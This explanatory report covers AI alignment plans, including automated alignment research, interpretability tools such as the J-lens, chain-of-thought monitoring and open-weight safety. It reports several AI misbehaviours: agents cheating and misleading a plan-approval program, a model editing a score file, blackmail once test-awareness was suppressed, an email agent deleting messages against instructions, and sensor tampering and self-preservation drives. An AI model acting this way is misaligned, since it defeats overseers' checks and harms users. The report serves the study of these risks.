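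Much like PGR, the score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the training closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across all the benchmarks, which prevented them from neglecting any one. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

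The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the conversations staged by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. The recruits contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities.

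The comparison favoured the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average across their ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose what to measure, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them.

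The researchers also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance. They gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the human literature first, so this does not mean that human ideas are useless.

Another experiment came closer to what Anthropic hopes to do. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72% of it. So a weaker model did help to align a stronger one. But the two models were only 2 points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), whereas a superintelligence would be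 much further ahead of its supervisors. Sonnet 5 had also used the Petri audit as its target throughout.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. They did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked for damage only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. Anthropic's blog gives the same study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence less well than the paper's own title.

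### The same model without a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where it had no benchmark to aim at. They gave each agent the central question of one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of Claude, separate credit for chips, and access to the open internet. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

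They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never returned to them. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their Claude budget unspent, even though their own AI reviewer had not accepted any draft. When it criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text.

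The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

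The two studies are compatible. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 things and keep the best, without knowing in advance which will work. Without a score, it has to judge whether an experiment answers the question. Alignment research needs both kinds of work, and the plan depends heavily on how much of that research people can turn into tasks with a reliable score.

### Who checks the checker

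If a model supervises its successor, someone has to make sure that the supervisor is honest. If another model does this, its honesty has to be checked too. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is assuming that Bob could not make up so much convincing detail, which would be false if Bob were a superintelligence. How far people can trust a piece of work therefore depends on what they know about whoever produced it.

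Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers need only match the best humans, so people would not be trying to outwit a superintelligence. People can also study how a model behaves as tasks become harder. For example, if they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train the model on level 1 and see whether it does honest work at level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3. A scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well wherever people can check, and it could also hold back its best research. Carlsmith accepts this, so his plan needs separate ways to prevent or detect scheming.

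Chen and colleagues faced a mild form of the problem. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor agents running the same model, and the monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor may have missed some. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

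### Flaws that both models share

Models from the same company often have similar training data and methods, so a supervisor may have the same blind spot as the model it supervises. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this even when no model is scheming. They imagine ten research papers that all suggest a new agent is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose a company initially thinks its new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would raise the odds that the model is not scheming to 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. If the papers are ten versions of one result, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is scheming. A company that counted them as independent would be badly overconfident, even if each paper were correct.

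Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, as when nearly all physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but they give reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

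Companies could respond by mapping which findings depend on the same assumptions, as some engineers already do in safety cases. They could also have agents condense a large body of research into a few experiments that people can check closely. Bowkis and colleagues propose both as research topics and think existing oversight methods, including debate, cannot yet combine this kind of evidence.

### Work whose quality is hard to judge

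Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they only need to see whether a number went up, as with the benchmark scores in Chen and colleagues' study. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they have to interpret experiments, but experts usually come to agree because new data keep correcting them. Conceptual research, in which he includes philosophy and some parts of alignment research, is the hardest to judge. There is often no experiment or proof to settle a dispute, so people have to think it through. Deciding whether a collection of tests shows that a superintelligence is safe would require a good deal of such thinking.

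He expects companies to automate the experimental work first and then use that automation to improve the methods for judging everything else. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since those that want AI to design medicines or write business plans need to know whether the work is any good. But a company that loses money on a bad business plan can try again, while a mistaken safety assessment might lead it to put a dangerous system into use.

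Leike gives a more practical answer in *Alignment is not solved*. If models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, developers can let them try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting ones. Wen and colleagues' results support this approach where the results can be filtered by score, though it is less clear that it works elsewhere. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that human experts later found, so they might make a useful filter. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

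Progress may also slow as failures become harder to observe. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour to train. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes days to measure, and may take many runs to appear even once. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

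### How errors add up

Suppose a company plans ten steps from today's models to a superintelligence, and each step has a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one fails.

The steps are probably not independent. The chance of completing all ten is 95% if a single hidden flaw decides whether they all succeed or all fail, and 50% if the failures never coincide. The steps may also become harder. If the chance of success is 99% at the first step and falls by one percentage point at each later step, the chance of completing all ten is about 57%. A failure can also damage later checks, because a misaligned agent would help to assess its successor.

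The 95% figure is a bigger problem than the multiplication. A company could estimate it only from its own safety assessments, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in those assessments are likely to go unnoticed.

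## Interpretability: looking inside the model

Most of the safety assessments described so far judge a model by what it does. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and it could add a separate source of evidence. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives the same answers during that test as a trustworthy model, but its internal activity may differ.

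### Amodei's promise of a scan

The best-known promise is in Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He admitted that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers do not know precisely why it chooses certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

Amodei wanted interpretability to work like a very accurate MRI machine for AI models. Developers would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, correct what they found, and scan again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

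He expected the full instrument to take longer. He would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the instrument might come several years too late. He hoped that controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability.

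A developer cannot easily tell whether it has met the 2027 goal of finding most faults. It can plant faults in a model and count how many the scan finds, but it does not know how many natural faults the scan has missed. Amodei did not name a test for whether the goal has been met.

He wrote that developers should treat a scan like a hidden exam, and avoid training a model to pass it or consulting it too often while they adjust the training. Suppose a scan detects a misaligned model nine times in ten, and a company scans the model ten times, adjusting it between scans without fixing the real fault. If the results are independent, the model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing at least one scan.

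Other executives have promised less. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had certainly not solved interpretability. He added that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain their reasons. Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that researchers should use techniques from neuroscience to study artificial networks.

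### One defence among four

By January 2026 interpretability had a smaller place in Amodei's plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) listed it as the second of four defences against AI systems that act against people. The first is training, which at Anthropic relies on a "constitution", a document of values and principles that Claude should follow. The third is monitoring models in use and publishing any problems. The fourth is coordination across the industry and society, which he thinks requires legislation, starting with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices.

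In this plan, interpretability might show whether training gave Claude the character that Anthropic wants it to have and describes in the constitution. Amodei compares a model to a clockwork watch that keeps good time now but will break down next month. Someone who opens the case may see the worn part. Similarly, researchers who understand a model's workings might predict what it would do in a situation they cannot set up, such as one in which it really could seize power.

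In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) reads the essay partly as marketing, because the constitution also distinguishes Claude from its competitors, though he does not think Amodei is insincere.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees with Amodei that AI poses massive risks but objects to how the essay treats people who think the danger is greater. Amodei warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and "quasi-religious" thinking about risk. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, replies that people can reach a high estimate by argument, and that some of Anthropic's own alignment researchers have done so.

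Greenblatt argues that if AI systems automate AI research, companies may soon have models vastly more capable than people. He does not think current methods would work on such models, and he says Amodei relies too much on evidence from current ones. An interpretability tool that works on today's Claude might fail on a successor with a different design. Greenblatt also complains that Amodei's essay gives the impression that Anthropic is dealing with the problem adequately. That is only partly fair, since Amodei writes that the worst companies could endanger everyone even if the best had excellent practices.

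### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can see every simulated neuron in a model, its connections and when it activates, according to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each neuron holds a number, called its activation, that changes as the model processes text.

But most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A model has far more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons and uses the same neurons in many patterns. Researchers call this superposition.

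A network with two neurons could represent three concepts: Dallas as the pattern (1, 0), jazz as (−0.5, 0.87) and apology as (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first neuron, so a researcher who watches only that neuron cannot always tell which one is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features. For a list of activations *x*, it gives each feature *i* a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero for nearly all of them. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' patterns *d*ᵢ in those strengths:

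*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size.

In the tiny network, the activations (2, 0) could represent Dallas at strength 2. They could also represent Dallas at strength 3 with jazz and apology at strength 1 each, because the extra amounts cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.5, so the autoencoder learns to use the first, shorter description.

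The penalty also distorts the result slightly. The autoencoder gets its lowest loss by setting the Dallas feature to 1.95 instead of 2, because this reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. A larger λ gives shorter lists of features and bigger errors.

Researchers, or another AI model, then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Some features are subtle, such as one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also amplify a feature to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

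Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

### Tracing one feature's effect on another

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. Two papers Anthropic published in March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a method for tracing this. The researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute, built from features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They run a prompt through the modified model and calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. They then draw an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

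A feature's contribution to a later feature is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. When the model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". If "Texas" had a strength of 4 and its connection to "Austin" had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2. The researchers remove the weakest arrows so that a person can read the graph.

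They then check the graph against the original model. In the Dallas example, they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would probably not have worked if the graph were a plausible but wrong account of how the model reached its answer.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even on short prompts it captured only part of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a few dozen words. At that rate nobody could work through everything the agents wrote in the Hugging Face incident. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so it cannot explain why the model draws on them.

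### A hidden objective planted in a model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a task closer to detecting a dangerous motive than tracing the answer to a geography question is. They gave a model invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such error was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these errors and to conceal this objective when asked.

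Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively.

This result is encouraging, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed. The three teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents about reward models, and they knew there was something to find. A company that scans an ordinary model before release does not know of a particular fault to look for and has no set of documents describing one.

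Anthropic has since made interpretability part of its checks on new models, and it reports the results in the system cards published with each release. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's researchers look for deception, scheming and different behaviour during tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised that some of its safety evaluations were tests. When the researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, it became more misaligned, so its answers alone would have made it look safer than it was.

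### Words that a model does not write

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to find concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not it does so. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, *h*, and it chooses its next word from the numbers at the final layer. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* at an earlier layer would alter the final numbers, at that point in the text and later. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

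*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying the numbers at a layer by *J* estimates what they would become at the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for *J*, and the patterns it finds the J-space. The averaging is important because a *J* computed from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever the model was doing on that prompt.

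Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. So the pattern was part of the reasoning that led to the answer.

They also used the lens to study misbehaviour. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to testing, it threatened blackmail some of the time. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which the researchers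 could not have learned from its behaviour in the test alone.

Another case came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had instructions to improve a system's performance score, but it instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. Anyone who compared the file with the system could have caught the cheating without a lens, but the lens added evidence that the model was not making an innocent mistake.

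In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens detected the words "secretly" and "fraud" even when the request was ordinary and the output looked normal. It detected nothing similar in an unmodified model. This is the closest of the three cases to what Amodei promised, though here too the researchers knew about the fault beforehand.

The method has considerable gaps. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and practised skills run largely outside it. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that was equally automatic might not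 appear in the J-space.

Anthropic has also used the findings to shape training. Researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved less dishonestly in tasks without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Amodei had advised against rewarding the lens readings directly, and this training did not do so. But the training helped put those words in the J-space, so they are weaker evidence of the model's good character.

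Outsiders have checked parts of the work. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, the two neuroscientists call the J-space an important step towards interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does the same with a small example.

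### Why Google DeepMind's researchers changed course

Nanda has become one of the main doubters of interpretability's larger promise. In March 2025 his team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. The team had tested whether classifiers that used an autoencoder's features could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations, did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

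Researchers at Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In their test on requests related to biological weapons, classifiers built on features were competitive with those built on raw activations and sometimes beat them. Both results can be right, since the data and the autoencoders differed. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder might turn up a concept nobody thought to look for. But if the aim is to catch a known danger, the Google DeepMind result favours trying a simple probe first.

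In May 2025 Nanda argued more generally, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that every current method leaves part of a model's activity unexplained and that researchers cannot tell whether that part matters. They may find signs of deception, but failing to find any does not prove that a model is honest. Nanda still thinks the research is worth doing, because tests of behaviour are unreliable too and a second imperfect method can catch some of what the first misses.

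The benefit of adding internal checks to behavioural tests depends on how often both miss the same deceptive models. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models, internal checks miss 30%, and the failures are independent, only 6% escape both. If the internal checks miss every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, 20% escape both, the same share as with behavioural tests alone.

Anthropic's people would accept much of this. Amodei had written a few weeks earlier that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* reports that Josh Batson, a research scientist at the company, describes the work as a biological type of analysis, unlike mathematics or physics. Biologists make useful diagnoses without understanding every cell. That is a good defence of the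 research, but a weaker defence of the word "reliably" in the 2027 goal.

In December 2025 Nanda's team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a model works, and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable answers, and start with the simplest method that might work. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, arguing that more than a decade of work on neurons and circuits gives little reason to expect the detailed understanding its supporters want.

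### Reading the chain of thought instead

The simplest method is often to read what the model writes. Another model can search the chain of thought for signs of trouble with a small fraction of the effort an attribution graph takes. Futurism reports that Bowen Baker, a research scientist at OpenAI, called this "pretty wildly successful" at finding models doing bad things. OpenAI also calculated that such a monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

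In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning because it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. It also often writes out its reasoning when it doesn't need to.

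The J-space research supports the first reason. Claude can reason silently only within a single pass through its layers, and it has to write out its thoughts to reason for longer. But models will probably become able to do more in one pass, and so need to write less down. Monitors may then stop being able to see simpler plans first and longer ones later.

A model's explanation can also differ from how it reached its answer, which weakens Altman's comparison with people who can explain their reasons. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier research at Anthropic in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. In another Anthropic experiment, from 2025, researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its chain of thought only 25% of the time on average, compared with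 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The models could answer these questions without writing down how they had used the hint, so the results are weaker evidence about long and difficult tasks.

The position paper called the opportunity "fragile" because changes in training or design could make written reasoning less informative, even if no developer intended it. It asked companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. This is easy while the results are good, but it constrains a company when a more capable model turns out to be harder to monitor than the one it replaces.

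In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, which helps explain why Altman and Brockman later put monitorability first in their proposal. If the decline continues, developers will have to rely more on tools such as the J-lens, which have so far succeeded mainly on faults that researchers planted or already suspected.

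## Open models and safety by design at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg argues that releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, protects against loss of control. Much interpretability research outside the large companies depends on such models. Neel Nanda could check some of Anthropic's J-space findings only because one was available, and Meta's Llama models made this kind of work possible for many researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also favours open models, but his remedy for loss of control is to replace today's language models with systems that cannot act outside the objectives people give them.

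### Zuckerberg's argument from scrutiny

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, alongside a version of Llama with 405 billion weights. He divided the harm AI might do into intentional and unintentional harm. Unintentional harm included bad health advice and, in more futuristic cases, models that copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. The newsletter Transformer took this to cover loss of control, which is a fair reading. Zuckerberg argued that open models should pose much less risk of unintentional harm because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them. He wrote that open-source software has been more secure for the same reason.

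In this mechanism, outsiders find and publish a fault that the developer missed, and somebody corrects it. This can prevent loss of control only if the fault is visible from outside, someone looks for it in time, and the correction reaches the copies that people are using.

### What outsiders can inspect

Meta publishes less than the term "open source" suggests. Users can download and alter its latest open model but do not get everything used to make it, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* (2026) explains. A commenter on LWN (2024), a news site for Linux developers, called the claim that Llama is open source "debatable at best", but acknowledged that Llama was more open than many alternatives.

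With the weights, a researcher can run the model without the company watching, read its activations, amplify a feature, or train the model further to see what changes. The researcher does not get the training data, the rewards used in training, or the company's records of what went wrong, and these matter when looking for hidden motives. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a planted objective, no team had the weights without the training data, so we can't infer from it how well outsiders would do with what Meta publishes.

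The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because a model's faults are not in lines of code that someone can correct. Programmers can read source code, so a reviewer who finds a faulty line can propose a better one, and others can check it. If an outsider shows that a model deceives users in some situation, somebody has to retrain the model and test it again, without knowing for certain whether the fault has gone or has only become rarer.

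Scrutinizing an open model also requires enough memory to hold its weights. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-weight Llama fills about 810 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, according to ICT Business' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy*. Its weights fill 60 gigabytes, or 15 if users compress them to half a byte each. Many more people can examine the small model, but large models are more likely to have the capabilities that loss of control would require.

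The biggest gap is that outsiders see the weights only after training ends, and some of the worst failures so far happened earlier. The Hugging Face break-in and the 2026 incident in which a Meta model reached another organisation both happened during tests. Zuckerberg has since proposed, in Meta's August essay *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), that companies give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. He mainly wants officials to use them to find and repair weak points in critical infrastructure, but the access would also help close this gap by letting officials examine the model itself.

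Openness has nevertheless helped safety research a good deal. Chen and colleagues tested their agents' methods on a small open model, and outsiders can repeat such work without asking a company's permission. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industry laboratories and come to look amazing because nobody challenged them. He thinks publication stops researchers from fooling themselves. That is a good reason to publish safety methods and results. Whether to publish the weights of a very capable model is a separate decision, because a company can't recall a released model the way it can correct a mistaken paper.

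### Released weights and the safeguards in them

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because everyone reached the model through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. If people hold 100,000 copies of a faulty model and replace 99% of them, 1,000 copies remain. Unlike old software, which mostly endangers whoever still runs it, an agent that acts on the internet can endanger everyone else.

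Anyone who holds a model's weights can continue its training, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this makes the safeguards of open-weight models easier to remove. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two such defences and found that small changes in the test conditions could make them fail. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that their models never learned it. These models withstood a far greater amount of hostile retraining than earlier defences had, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

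That research is about misuse. The outlook for loss of control is probably worse, because planning and persistence make an agent useful and are therefore harder for developers to leave out than a body of knowledge. Whoever runs an open-weight model also decides what it can reach and whether anyone monitors it, and is not bound by anything like OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an activity after certain alerts.

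### LeCun's guardrails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on X that an agent working on her email had started deleting messages, although she had told it to ask before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's computer. It kept deleting messages when she ordered it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to end it. She thought the large inbox had forced the agent to condense its record of the conversation, and that her instruction had been lost in the process. She called it a rookie mistake on her part.

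This would not count as loss of control, since she stopped the agent, but her safeguard was a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could act without it. LeCun thinks all language models have this kind of weakness. In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he calls them "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants a system built so that it must fulfil the goal people give it and respect the guardrails.

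LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises its six modules, three of which do most of the work here. The actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state *s* that would follow. The cost module gives that state a number, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest one. In his slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) splits the cost into a task objective and an immutable guardrail objective:

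Cost = *T*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)

For example, a household robot might have to carry a cup of hot tea across a room where a small child is playing. It can walk straight across or go round by the wall. *T* is the time in seconds, and *G* is 1,000 times the predicted chance of hitting the child.

| Route | Time | Predicted chance of collision | *T* | *G* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 s | 5% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
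| By the wall | 25 s | 0.1% | 25 | 1 | 26 |

The guardrail makes the robot go by the wall instead of straight across, even if nobody trained it on tea or children, because the robot checks every plan against the same cost function before choosing one. The design may also be easier to inspect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that the agent plans explicitly, using a world model that only makes predictions, so researchers who could read the predicted states could see what the agent expects to happen.

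The word "must" is harder to justify. If the world model wrongly put the chance of a collision at 1%, the direct route would cost 20 and the robot would take it. It would also go straight across if the way round took more than 59 seconds, because the other terms in a sum can always outweigh the one for collisions. If the designer forbade every plan that carries a risk, the robot would never move, because every plan carries some risk. So somebody has to decide how much danger to the child is acceptable.

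Meta has tried part of this design. Its V-JEPA 2 model, from June 2025, controlled robot arms that picked up and moved objects. The model chose actions whose predicted result looked most like a picture of the goal. It used no other criterion, so the experiment supports the design's planning method but did not test its guardrails.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI. But he objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the cost module. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby.

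The first group could work against human control. A robot penalized for low battery charge has a reason to stop people from refusing to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not help much, because many goals, including designing a better solar cell, are easier to reach with more power and without interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

The kindly drives have a different problem, which is that they may misjudge situations missing from their training data. Byrnes imagines engineers building one by having people label video according to whether the humans in it are happy or in pain, training a network on the labels, and freezing it inside the cost module. The network might then give the best possible score to a room full of people strapped to beds and drugged into gratitude, because nobody labelled a scene like that. A second network, the critic, has to estimate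 the future cost of plans unlike any the system has tried, and its estimates may also be wrong.

The planner makes both errors worse because it searches for the lowest cost, including costs that are low by mistake. In the tea example, suppose *G* depends on collisions that a bump sensor registers. The robot could spend 5 seconds covering the sensor and then walk straight across, while still obeying the guardrail exactly as the engineers wrote it. The total cost would be 15, which is lower than for either route without tampering.

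A hard-wired objective therefore moves the hard part of alignment from making the system obey to writing down what it should obey.

LeCun answered a simpler version of this argument in 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that a robot sent for coffee will protect itself, since it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. In a reply reproduced on the French site Parlons Futur, LeCun said the robot loses this motive once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and that competent engineers could add new terms when unforeseen behaviour appeared.

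The point about coffee is right for errands that end, but companies also want agents for work that has no end point, such as keeping a network secure. Adding terms later fits awkwardly with the 2022 paper, which says the hard-wired part of the cost must not be modifiable from outside. Engineers could still change that part between versions, but that would be iterative deployment again, with the same limits.

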